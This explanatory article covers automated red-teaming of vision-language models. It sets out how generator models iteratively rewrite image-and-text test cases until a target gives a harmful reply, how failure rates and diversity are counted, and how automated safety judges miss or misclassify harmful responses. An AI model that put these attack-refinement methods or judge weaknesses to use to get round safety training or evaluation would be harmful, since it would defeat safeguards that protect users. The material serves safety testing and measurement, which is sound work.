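# Measuring failure detection in automated red-teaming of vision-language models

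## How automated red-teaming of vision-language models works and what is measured

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find out where it fails before anyone hostile does. The name comes from Cold War military exercises in which a "red team" played the enemy. The practice later spread to computer security, and from there to AI development. In automated red-teaming of vision-language models, AI systems do most of the work. One creates pictures and questions that might draw a harmful answer from the model under test, and another reads the answers and picks out the harmful ones. Developers run these tests before they release a model. Researchers also use them to compare models or testing methods, which requires numerical measures.

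A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. A user can photograph a rash or a broken boiler and ask what to do. *MSTS* (2025), a safety test suite for VLMs, notes that developers increasingly build these models into chat assistants and other consumer products, where a bad answer might encourage self-harm or drug use. Developers train VLMs to refuse dangerous requests, but the training leaves gaps, and a picture and a sentence that are each harmless alone can be harmful together.

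### One test case from start to finish

The target model is the VLM under test. The generator produces test cases, each of which is one image-and-text input. It usually combines a language model, which writes the text, with an image model, which makes the picture. The judge, more often another model than a person, decides whether the target's response is harmful.

Suppose a bookshop runs a VLM as a shopping assistant whose only rule is never to give away the ending of a detective novel, so the harm being tested for is a spoiler. The generator first picks a situation, such as a customer who has nearly finished a book and is wondering whether to go on. Its language model writes a question asking whether the last thirty pages are worth losing sleep over, along with a one-line description of a picture. Its image model turns the description into a photograph of a paperback on a bedside table.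 The target model receives the question and the photograph and replies that the last chapters are tense, and the judge finds no spoiler in the reply.

Some tests stop there. In a test with refinement, the generator receives the reply and the verdict and writes a second version of the same situation, in which the customer asks which character most readers misjudge. The target names the murderer. The judge marks the response as harmful, the tester records one failure, and the round ends after two attempts. If the target had not named the murderer, the generator would have kept writing new versions until it used up its attempt budget, the number of attempts allowed before a round counts as unsuccessful.

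*TRUST-VLM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this loop to real harms. Its generator fixes one activity at the start of each round and keeps it through every refinement, so the subject of the test doesn't drift. Two moderation models, which specialise in recognising harmful text, judge each reply, and it counts as harmful if either one flags it. If neither does, a classifier identifies the type of reply, such as a refusal or a deflection, and the generator gets a matching instruction for its next try. Successful rounds needed fewer than seven refinements on average in every harm category and for every target model. Generating a successful case took about 70 seconds for the text and 6 for the image, much faster than a person could work.

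A failure is one harmful response to one test case. The flaw that causes it is a weakness, and one weakness can cause many failures. If the bookshop's assistant names the culprit whenever someone asks about a novel's characters, a generator can collect fifty failures from fifty novels, but the bookshop will learn nothing new after the first few.

### Why the success rate is not enough

Somebody who wants to misuse a model needs one attack that works. A developer who wants to repair it needs to know about as many weaknesses as possible. Chen and colleagues accordingly give red-teaming two aims, to reveal risks effectively and to cover as many aspects of them as possible, and they write that maximising attack success is not the goal. (The results they quote in their own introduction are all success rates. The habit is hard to break.)

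Both low and high attack success rates can mislead. *TreeTeaming* (Li, Li and Shao, 2026) ran a published attack, MML, against twelve VLMs. It succeeded on 97.8% of questions against GPT-4o and on none against LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker open model. LLaVA-1.5 was not safer than GPT-4o. MML depends on a visual skill that LLaVA-1.5 lacks, so the attack never tested its safety training. The paper's own method, which tries many strategies, reached 100% against LLaVA-1.5. A high rate can mislead because it may come from a single weakness that the generator hits repeatedly.

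*GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's account of an automated red-teaming agent, calls for attacks that are "diverse and valid", where a valid attack stays within the limits that a real attacker would face. *ARMS* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing red-teaming of vision-language models either sticks to a narrow set of adversarial patterns or depends heavily on manual engineering.

### The four measures

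Evaluators therefore put three other measures beside the success rate.

| Measure | Question | Computed on | Better for the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure detection rate (FDR) | How often does the judge find a failure? | The target's responses | Higher |
| Diversity | How much do the test cases differ from one another? | The set of inputs | Higher |
| Alignment with the target harm | How closely does a test case match the harm it is meant to test? | Each input, against a description of the harm | Higher |
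| Test-case toxicity | What share of the test cases do detectors flag as harmful? | The inputs | Lower |

In the bookshop example, fifty photographs of the same paperback with fifty versions of the same question would have low diversity. A picture of a garden with a question about soil would have poor alignment because it has nothing to do with spoilers. A customer bluntly demanding the murderer's name would be a toxic test case. Testers prefer low toxicity because a simple filter can catch openly harmful inputs, and because most real users send harmless ones.

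"Better" in the table means better for the person running the test, so a high FDR reflects well on the generator but poorly on the target model. Once the test cases exist, an evaluator needs the target's responses only to compute the FDR, not the other three measures.

Some of the terms are easy to confuse. Chen and colleagues use FDR to mean "fault detection rate", and Li and colleagues report an "attack success rate". Neither is related to the false discovery rate, which statisticians also abbreviate as FDR. "Alignment" here refers to how well a test case fits a harm, whereas in most AI safety writing it refers to how well a model fits human values. Test-case toxicity describes only the input to a model, although "toxicity" often describes a model's output.

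### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Measuring diversity and alignment requires a number for how similar two items are. Evaluators usually compute it from embeddings. A trained model represents each text or image as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar items have embeddings that are close together. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation.

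Let the photograph of the paperback on a bedside table have the embedding a = (3, 4), a photograph of the same paperback on a shelf b = (4, 3), and a photograph of a garden c = (4, −3). Each is an arrow from the origin, and each arrow has length 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. To compute it, multiply the matching numbers, add the products, and divide by the two lengths:

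cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (length of a × length of b)

With these invented embeddings, the cosine similarity of the two paperbacks is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. For the bedside paperback and the garden it is (12 − 12) / 25 = 0, a right angle. A value of 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite direction. Vector length doesn't affect the result, so doubling a to (6, 8) leaves its similarity to b at 0.96.

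Evaluators use the cosine in two ways. To measure diversity, they want low similarity between test cases, so they subtract the cosine from 1; the two paperbacks score 0.04. To measure alignment, they want high similarity between a test case and a description of the harm, so they use the cosine directly. Comparing a picture with a sentence only works if one model embeds both in the same space. Chen and colleagues use CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, for these comparisons, and BERT, a text model, to compare text with text.

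### Where the measures come from

The scheme developed over about three years, mostly from text-only work. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) already plotted how often a chatbot replied offensively, how similar the test questions were, and how many of the questions were themselves offensive. For image generators, *ART* (2024) ran safety detectors on both the prompts and the resulting pictures, and Chen and colleagues later reused its detectors.

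Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024) extended the automated loop to VLMs in *Arondight*. One model made the images, and a language model wrote the text. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results its trainers want, steered the language model. Liu and colleagues tested ten VLMs from early 2024 or earlier on fourteen scenarios that OpenAI prohibited, including fraud, political lobbying and health consultation. They ran each query ten times and scored it by its most harmful response.

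With a single question per attempt, the method succeeded on an average of 84.5% of queries against GPT-4 across the fourteen scenarios, and 56.36% against Qwen-VL, an open model. When the generator could ask a chain of three questions, the GPT-4 average rose to 87.21%. The single-question success rate against GPT-4 varied widely by scenario; it was 35% for adult content and 99% for economic harm.

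Liu and colleagues also described a conflict between success and diversity. A generator rewarded only for harmful responses tends to keep producing whatever worked first. They therefore added rewards for randomness, novelty and a close match between text and image, measured by cosine similarity. Their prompts scored 0.58 and 0.56 on two measures of text diversity, compared with 0.05 to 0.24 for the baseline methods. They published success rates and diversity scores but no toxicity score for the finished test cases, and they used the match between text and image only as a training signal.

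Two later papers copied these figures wrongly, so the original is the better source for comparing methods. Chen and colleagues list *Arondight*'s success rates on Qwen-VL as 82%, 35% and 92% for illegal activity, adult content and violent content. Those are its GPT-4 figures; the Qwen-VL figures for a single question are 22%, 9% and 35%. The error understates their own method's lead. Li and colleagues report 0.56 as *Arondight*'s image diversity, but Liu and colleagues computed that figure on text.

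At ICML 2025, Chen and colleagues reported all four measures together. Against LLaVA-1.5, their method had an FDR of 95%. Diversity was 0.88 for text and 0.50 for images, alignment was 0.76 and 0.26, and toxicity was 11.67% and 51%. The alignment scores come from different embedding models, BERT for text and CLIP for images, so the 0.26 need not mean that the images were off target.

### The designs of TRUST-VLM and TreeTeaming

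Chen and colleagues name six categories of harm (harassment, hate, illegal activity, self-harm, sexual content and violence) and have the generator produce a specific activity for each round. Li and colleagues instead start from the 500 harmful questions in SafeBench, a public collection with 50 questions in each of ten categories. The categories include fraud and malware but also legal, financial and health advice, where it is harder to tell a harmful answer from a merely unqualified one.

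| | Chen and colleagues, TRUST-VLM | Li and colleagues, TreeTeaming |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Six harm categories, 50 rounds each | 500 SafeBench questions in ten categories |
| Target models | Four open models and GPT-4o | Ten open models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Refinements | Limits of 5, 10, 20 and 50 per round | Up to five per sample, with up to 15 strategies |
| Judge | Llama Guard 2 and MD-Judge; either is enough | Llama Guard 3 |
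| Measures | All four | Success rate, diversity and toxicity; no alignment score |

All of these targets are older than today's frontier models. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024. Rates such as 95% help show how the measurements behave, but they don't measure the safety of current systems.

Six categories of 50 rounds each make 300 rounds per target, but Chen and colleagues did not use 300 everywhere. They ran 200 rounds against GPT-4o and report 200 test cases for the FDR on LLaVA-1.5. The toxicity figures for LLaVA-1.5 probably come from a different number of cases, because 11.67% matches 35 out of 300 but no whole number out of 200.

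Li and colleagues designed *TreeTeaming* (CVPR 2026) to explore new strategies because, in their view, the earlier system TRUST-VLM refines its test cases only within the one strategy its designers chose in advance. In TreeTeaming, a language model proposes strategies and arranges them in a tree, with broad ideas as branches and concrete versions as leaves. After each step, the system either improves a promising strategy or adds a new one. It tries each strategy on 50 randomly chosen questions while the tree is growing, then runs the remaining questions at the end. The average success rate over the twelve targets was 89.48%, with 87.6% against GPT-4o and 61.6% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

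Because the system invents its own strategies, Li and colleagues measure how much the strategies differ, separately from how much the individual texts and images differ. Measuring strategy diversity comes closer to counting weaknesses than TRUST-VLM's diversity scores do, though two strategies can still exploit the same flaw. Instead of an alignment score, they use a small VLM to give a yes-or-no answer on whether each test case carries out its assigned strategy. A test case can pass this check even if it no longer targets the harm in the original question.

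## Counting failures: test cases, attempts and averages

The failure detection rate (FDR) is a fraction:

FDR = trials in which the judge finds a failure ÷ all trials counted

Evaluators differ on what counts as one trial and on which trials they leave out, so two rates with the same name can measure different things. (The judge can also be wrong about a response, which is a separate problem.)

### What counts as one trial

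Suppose the bookshop runs ten rounds with an attempt budget of five. Its assistant gives away the ending on the first attempt in six rounds, on the third attempt in two, and never in the other two. The generator has then sent 6 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 22 test cases and found eight failures. With these invented numbers, simple arithmetic gives three rates:

| Trial | Failures ÷ trials | FDR |
|---|---|---|
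| A round of up to five attempts | 8 ÷ 10 | 80% |
| The first attempt of each round | 6 ÷ 10 | 60% |
| Every test case sent | 8 ÷ 22 | 36% |

The 80% is how often a customer who keeps asking gets a spoiler, and the 60% is how often a customer gets one by asking once. The 36% is harder to interpret because each round stops at its first failure. A round where the model fails on the first attempt adds one test case to the total, while a round where it never fails adds five.

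A trial can also be a harmful question that the tester tries several times. Liu and colleagues' attack success rate of 84.5% against GPT-4 is based on ten tries per question, although the metric's name doesn't show this.

*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), which tests text models with prompts written from the viewpoint of invented people, counts success in two units. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed, and the "iteration" rate is the share of iterations with at least one success. For example, if every iteration sent five prompts, and half of the iterations had exactly one success and the rest had none, the attack success rate would be 10% and the iteration rate 50%.

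### Fault detection, attack success, fooling and failure rates

The most common name for this rate is "attack success rate". Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define it as the fraction of attacks judged successful in eliciting undesirable behaviour, and they find that its precise meaning varies between studies and even within them. Chen and colleagues call their rate the "fault detection rate", which is slightly misleading because a fault in software testing is the underlying flaw, whereas their rate counts harmful responses.

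"Failure rate" usually refers to the target's failures, but a "failed attack" is one the target withstood, so it helps to check whose failure an author means.

*FuzzingRL* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator to produce questions that VLMs get wrong, such as how many cars a photograph would show if someone added twenty more. It reports a fooling rate, which is 1 minus the target's accuracy. Miscounting cars is a mistake but not a harmful response, so a fooling rate is not comparable with an attack success rate.

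The paper's headline figure is probably attributed to the wrong model. One table gives the trained generator a fooling rate of 34.47% against GPT-4o, but that rate exactly matches the 65.53% accuracy the paper reports elsewhere for a different target, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Another table gives GPT-4o an accuracy of 83.86%, which would mean a fooling rate of about 16% by subtraction.

### Which trials stay in the denominator

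Some targets misbehave before anyone attacks them. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email. Each test begins with a plain risky request, called the seed case. If the agent refuses it, a generator rewrites the case up to three times. The paper reports one rate for only the seed cases that the agent initially refused and another for all seed cases.

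The two rates together reveal how often the agent refused at the start, a figure that Zhou and colleagues do not list. Every case that the agent did not refuse counts as a failure in the all-case rate, so:

share refused at first = (1 − all-case rate) ÷ (1 − refused-only rate)

| Target agent | Refused cases only | All cases | Share refused at first (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 45.6% | 72.6% | 50% |
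| GPT-5 | 52.2% | 76.8% | 49% |
| o4-mini | 55.8% | 85.2% | 33% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to put safety first | 30.6% | 49.2% | 73% |

These figures come from the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as generator. About half of the seed cases worked on GPT-5-mini with no attack. The all-case rate counts these cases as successes for every generator, so it understates the differences between them. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller generator, reached 25.9% on refused cases against DeepSeek-R1's 45.6%, a gap of almost 20 points. On all cases, the gap is under 10 points.

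The refused-only rate is better for judging a generator, and the all-case rate is better for judging a target. Comparing targets by the refused-only rate is risky because targets refuse different cases. For example, the o4-mini figure is based on a third of the seeds, and the GPT-5 figure on about half.

*Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies models that steer robots from camera images and written instructions, uses separate denominators for different success rates. Ordinary task success is measured over all test episodes. A second rate is measured over selected pairs of an episode and an attacker's goal, and shows how often the robot can reach that goal when told to directly. Attack success is measured only over an "attackable" subset. Within that subset, a search that finds no attack stays in the denominator and counts as zero. Excluding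 failed searches would inflate the rate.

Invalid test cases also affect what a failure rate means. Xu and colleagues separately report the share of questions that cannot be answered from the image. With an untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B as generator, that share was 100%, and the table lists a fooling rate of 0.00%. This rate is not evidence that the target can handle difficult questions, because the target received no valid ones.

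### Testing with or without filters

Many products use an input filter to block suspicious requests before they reach the model and an output filter to hold back harmful replies. Chen and colleagues assume that the tester is the developer, who can switch these filters off to study the model itself. They tested the four open models without filters, but GPT-4o came with both kinds. They report an FDR of 82.04% for GPT-4o with its filters and 95% for LLaVA-1.5 without any, so the 13-point gap cannot show how much safer GPT-4o's own training made it.

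In an invented example, a tester sends 100 test cases, an input filter blocks 40, and the target gives harmful replies to 30 of the remaining 60. The failure rate is 30% for the whole product and 50% for the cases that got through the filter. Without the filter, the rate across all 100 cases could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on how the target would have answered the blocked cases.

When a product has an output filter, the result also depends on whether the judge reads the reply before or after the filter. A harmful reply that the filter blocks is a failure of the model but not of the product. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) keeps separate results for each combination of target and guardrail, which avoids mixing the two kinds of failure.

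### TRUST-VLM's failure rates

On the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, Chen and colleagues compared TRUST-VLM with two published collections of test cases:

| Source of test cases | FDR | Refinement after an unsuccessful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| TRUST-VLM | 95% | Yes |
| JailBreakV-28K | 72% | No |
| RTVLM | 24% | No |

Chen and colleagues credit the difference to their feedback mechanism, which is probably partly right. But the collections are fixed, so each case in them got one attempt, while TRUST-VLM could keep rewriting a case until it worked. The 95% is also a rate per round, while the other two figures are rates per test case. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this kind of mismatch to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. The subjects also differ, since two thirds of the RTVLM cases that Chen and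 colleagues list concern politics or race, which are not among TRUST-VLM's six harm categories.

A fairer comparison would use TRUST-VLM's rate with no refinements. Chen and colleagues plotted the FDR for limits from 0 to 50 refinements and report that it rose rapidly over the first few, so much of the 95% must come from retries. Most categories reached about 90% or more within 10 refinements and then levelled off.

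They also plotted the FDR of all four open models at limits of 5, 10, 20 and 50. It rose with the limit, but most rounds needed fewer than five refinements, so the larger limits affected only a minority of them. They published these results as curves without exact values, which makes it hard to compare another method with theirs at a particular limit.

A limit of 10 refinements allows 11 attempts, because the original test case counts as the first. The extra attempt makes little difference at a limit of 10, but at a limit of 1 it doubles the number of attempts.

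The same paper reports an FDR of 99% for TRUST-VLM in a separate comparison with HADES, a jailbreak attack that optimises the image and the text together. The diversity and alignment scores are the same as those reported with the 95% FDR. The discussion of the comparison does not explain the four-point difference.

### How retries raise the rate

Let p be the chance that one attempt produces a failure. The chance that it doesn't is 1 − p, and the chance that k independent attempts all come to nothing is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one failure in k attempts is therefore:

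1 − (1 − p)^k

If a target fails on 20% of single attempts (p = 0.2), the probability that it fails at least once in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

This holds only if every question has the same p. Imagine an "even" target, for which every question has p = 0.2, and a "split" target, for which half of the questions have p = 0.4 and the other half have p = 0. Both fail on 20% of single attempts, but arithmetic gives very different results once the tester retries:

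| Attempts allowed | Even target | Split target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 32% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% |
| 20 | 99% | 50% |

The success rate on the split target can never exceed 50%, because no number of retries helps with a question that has no chance of success. A tester therefore can't predict the success rate over more attempts from the single-attempt rate without also knowing how the chance of success varies between questions.

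Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a forecasting method. They try each question n times and fit a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the chances of success. The fit produces a number α, which determines how quickly the rate grows with more tries. The forecast for a larger number N is:

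rate at N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − rate at n tries) × (n ÷ N)^α

If a target fails on 60% of questions within 100 tries, the calculated forecast for 1,000 tries is 84% when α is 0.4 and 75% when α is 0.2. In their tests on text models, forecasts for 1,000 tries based on 100 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

More tries can also reverse a ranking. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the text did worse than the ADV-LLM method on a single try but had overtaken it by 15 tries. Testing each method once would therefore have led someone to pick the less effective one for an attacker who can try 15 times.

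Their model gives every question some chance of success, however small, so the forecast approaches 100% with enough tries. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that this did not fit its data, in which some harmful requests worked on nearly every try and many never worked in 100 tries. Its modified model adds a group of questions with zero chance of success, which keeps the forecast below 100%, as with the split target.

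It is difficult to establish whether such a ceiling is real. A question with a 1% chance of causing a failure on each try has a 37% chance of causing none in 100 tries, so some questions that appear never to cause failures may just cause them rarely. That difference matters a great deal to a developer whose model will answer millions of requests.

The number of attempts at which the rate levels off also depends on the target model. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) counts a goal as reached if any of the first B attempts succeeds. Raising B from 10 to 20 added very little for Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 70B, but most of the improvement for OpenAI's open gpt-oss models came between 10 and 50. A test that stopped at 10 attempts would have come close to the final rate for Qwen and Llama, but it would have made the gpt-oss models look considerably safer against a persistent attacker than they are.

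### When attempts are not independent

The retry formula assumes that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. Refinement is meant to break that assumption by letting the generator learn from failed attempts. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect on GPT-5-mini, with three attempts per refused case in each setup. Independent attempts succeeded on 34.2% of cases. The rate was 37.8% when the generator could see its earlier attempts, and 45.6% when it could also see what the agent had done in response. Readers therefore need to know what the generator saw between attempts as well as how many attempts it had.

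Randomness in the target also matters. Chen and colleagues set their open targets to pick the most likely next word every time, so the same input should always get the same reply. Resending an unchanged test case would have achieved nothing, so any improvement had to come from the generator's rewriting.

Chouldechova and colleagues varied this randomness using 100 harmful prompts. The average single-attempt success rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest settings, but the distribution of success chances across prompts changed greatly. As with the even and split targets, the average alone would not have shown this change.

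A tester might also want to know how reliably an attack works. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts the usual rule, which counts one success in k attempts as enough, with a stricter rule that requires all k to succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of passing the strict rule is p^k. With five attempts, the even target scores 0.03% and the split target 0.5% (calculated here), so their order reverses. The strict rule suits a tester who wants a failure that engineers can reproduce, while the usual rule is enough for an attacker who needs one harmful answer.

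### Counting attempts to the first failure

Two targets can have the same 90% failure rate within ten attempts even if one fails on the first attempt and the other on the eighth. Counting the attempts up to the first failure shows this difference.

An average number of attempts has to account for rounds that never succeed. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* counts each of these rounds as K attempts, the full budget. Its "average total attempts" adds these attempts to those made up to the first success in each successful round, then divides by the total number of rounds. In the bookshop example, this is 22 ÷ 10 = 2.2 attempts.

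Averaging attempts over successful rounds alone can make the harder target look easier to break. With a budget of five, successful rounds take an average of 2.6 attempts against the even target and 2.1 against the split target (arithmetic), even though the split target fails in 46% of rounds and the even target in 67%. The split target's average leaves out the questions on which it never fails. Counting each unsuccessful round as five attempts gives averages of 3.4 for the even target and 3.7 for the split target, which correctly shows that the split target is harder to break. Chen and colleagues' average of fewer than seven refinements has the same weakness because it covers only successful rounds.

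Counting unsuccessful rounds at the full budget K makes the average depend on K. A tester who raises the budget from 5 to 50 will get a higher average from the same target, so the average is meaningful only when reported with its budget.

An attempt can also include several messages. Liu and colleagues' chain of three questions, for example, is one attempt but three queries to the target. *Multi-Turn Adaptive Prompting Attack on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore limits methods by number of queries. It adds up the queries its own method used across the dataset, runs each competing method repeatedly until it has used about the same total, and reports the success rate with the average number of queries. This equalizes the total number of queries but not the number per question, so a method can use few queries on easy questions and many on hard ones.

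Recording the attempt on which each round first succeeded requires no extra testing and lets the tester calculate the FDR for every smaller budget from the same run. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* calculates its one-attempt and three-attempt rates from its five-attempt runs this way.

### Checking a published denominator

A percentage can show how many trials it was calculated from, because the number of failures must be a whole number. TRUST-VLM's text toxicity of 11.67% on LLaVA-1.5 is possible with 300 test cases but not with the 200 that Chen and colleagues report for the FDR.

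The other toxicity figures in the same table fit this pattern. For JailBreakV-28K, 5.33% and 57.67% are 16 and 173 out of 300. For RTVLM, 58.17% is 349 out of 600 and doesn't fit 200 or 300. An appendix lists 300 cases for JailBreakV-28K and 600 for RTVLM. The failure rates of 95%, 72% and 24% don't show how many cases were used, because they give whole numbers with 200, 300 or 600. The paper may have used 200 cases for the FDR and the full sets for toxicity, or the 200 may be an error.

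The GPT-4o results are more puzzling. Chen and colleagues report an FDR for each of six categories and an average of 82.04%. Adding the six rates and dividing by six gives 78.1% (arithmetic). The likely reason is that the categories had different numbers of rounds and the published average is weighted, meaning that larger categories count for more:

weighted average = total failures in all categories ÷ total rounds in all categories

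One set of whole numbers reproduces every published percentage:

| Category | Reported FDR | Counts that would fit (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 96.00% | 48 of 50 |
| Violence | 95.83% | 23 of 24 |
| Hate | 75.56% | 34 of 45 |
| Harassment | 75.00% | 9 of 12 |
| Self-harm | 70.00% | 14 of 20 |
| Sexual content | 56.25% | 9 of 16 |
| Average | 82.04% | 137 of 167 |

This supports the weighting explanation but conflicts with the 200 rounds and more than 160 successes mentioned in the text. The 82.04% figure also cannot be a share of 200, since 164 successes would be 82.00% and 165 would be 82.50%. Explaining the discrepancy would require the raw counts.

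Which average to use depends on the question. The unweighted average of 78.1% treats the six harms as equally important. The weighted average gives the share of all rounds that ended in a failure, but it also depends on how the tester distributed the rounds. If Chen and colleagues had run only the illegal-activity rounds, the average would have been 96% with no change in GPT-4o. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* avoids this dependence by giving its four groups of tasks equal weight. The two averages are identical when every category has 50 rounds, as in the LLaVA-1.5 setup.

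## Deciding whether a response is a failure

A failure rate is based on a judge's verdicts, which can be wrong. Two careful judges can also disagree because they define a harmful response differently.

### What counts as harmful

When a customer asks the bookshop's assistant who the murderer is, the assistant might refuse, give a harmless answer such as that the last chapters are tense, give a vague hint to watch the people closest to the victim, or name the doctor, which is a usable spoiler. Most judges will classify the refusal and the spoiler correctly, but they differ on the hint.

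Papers also differ on whether a wrong answer counts as a failure. Suppose the assistant confidently names the gardener, who is innocent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compares automated judges with human labels on responses to text attacks, would count this answer as harmful, because its labellers rated willingness to comply and ignored accuracy. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) sorts responses into rejective, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect and successful, so it would not count the answer as a success. A developer checking whether safety training holds should probably count the answer as a failure, but someone estimating how much damage a model could do should not.

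A graded scale keeps these distinctions, but calculating a failure rate still requires a cut-off. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses five levels, from open refusal at 1 to full compliance at 5, and treats level 3 ("partial compliance") and above as harmful. The hint could be scored as a 3 or as a 2, an indirect refusal.

Noe, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese*, use a five-point scale that runs in the opposite direction. A 1 is a severe violation, a 2 is a milder one, a 3 is safe but useless, and 4 and 5 are safe and useful. A yes-or-no verdict would merge the last three scores and hide that a VLM can look safe by giving useless responses. The model clearly misread the picture in 38 of the responses they studied. Of these, 25 were safe but useless, nine were unsafe and four were safe and useful. A model that can't read pictures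 may therefore have a low failure rate without having learned to avoid harm.

### Types of judge

Human labels are the usual reference, but they are slow and expensive, so most tests use an automated judge. The main types handle the vague hint differently:

| Judge | How it decides | Verdict on the vague hint |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Applies a written definition or scale | Depends on the definition |
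| Phrase matching | Looks for a standard refusal at the start | Failure, because there is no refusal |
| Safety classifier | Looks for harmful content | Depends on the wording; neutral language may pass |
| General model, single verdict | Follows written instructions | Depends on the instructions |
| General model, scoring rubric | Rates qualities such as how specific the reply is | Low score; a failure only if it clears the cut-off |

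In a test with refinement, this verdict also determines whether the generator gets another try. Chen and colleagues treat an ambiguous reply as safe if neither classifier flags it, so the round continues. A stricter judge would have counted the reply as a failure and ended the round.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges on two sets of human-labelled responses to text attacks. Mu used the same general language model for the five judges that need one. JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each, did best on both sets, agreeing with the human labels on 92.3% and 95.2% of responses. StrongReject, which gives refusals a zero and rates other replies for how specific and convincing they are, came second. Judges that gave a single overall verdict did worse. The team behind JADES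 also built one of the two datasets, but JADES led on the other too, which suggests that this connection does not fully explain its lead.

The second dataset contains 330 responses, 73 of them harmful, and no refusals. On it, a single-verdict judge called JailbreakBench had an accuracy of 85.5%, compared with 77.9% for a judge that never flagged anything. Its precision, the share of flagged responses that really are harmful, was 64.7%. By calculation, the published figures are consistent with a judge that flagged 85 responses, 55 correctly and 30 wrongly, and missed 18 harmful ones. That would give a failure rate of 25.8%, compared with a true rate of 22.1%. The two rates are close despite the 48 errors because the wrong flags and the misses partly cancel out.

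Mistakes also vary with the type of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found language models generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. This weakness matters for TreeTeaming because its questions include requests for legal, financial and health advice.

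### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

Two numbers describe a yes-or-no judge. Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless responses that it clears. The false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. Together they determine the rate that the judge will report on average:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

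A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 would give a measured failure rate of 14.3% when the true rate is 5%, and 52.5% when the true rate is 50%. The error is larger at 5% because more of the responses are harmless, which gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. Out of 1,000 responses at that rate, 50 would be harmful, and the judge would flag about 48 of them along with 95 harmless ones. At high rates the judge underestimates failures, and a true rate of 90% would be measured as 86.5%. Missed failures and false alarms would cancel out at a true rate of about 67%.

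Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For an observed rate of 14.25%, this gives 0.0425 ÷ 0.85, or 5%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models used as judges.

Correcting the observed failure rate for the judge's errors works only if the judge flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when its denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is small. With a sensitivity of 0.34 and a specificity of 0.95, the denominator is 0.29, so an error of one percentage point in the observed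 rate becomes an error of about 3.5 points in the corrected rate.

*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, points out that when a judge reports no failures, this puts no limit on the true failure rate unless people have independently labelled some responses. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026), small language models used as judges put compliant answers in the class for evasive ones, and on one dataset they reported that 0.0% of attacks succeeded. Such a judge could agree with a much larger model on almost four fifths of responses while under-reporting successful attacks by a factor of more than twenty. Publishing how many responses the judge put in each class would expose the problem without extra work.

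Sensitivity and specificity come from a calibration set, a sample of responses that both people and the judge have labelled. If people found m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless responses in it, and the test itself is very large, Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance of the corrected rate reduces to:

variance ≈ [(1 − true rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ m₀ + (true rate)² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ m₁] ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

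For the judge above and a true failure rate of 5%, a calibration set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses gives a 95% margin of error of roughly ±6.6 percentage points (our calculation). This margin is larger than the rate itself, and running more test cases won't reduce it. With 20 harmful and 180 harmless responses, the margin falls to about ±4.9 points, because at low failure rates nearly all the uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's specificity. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend using a small pilot sample to decide how many responses of each kind to label.

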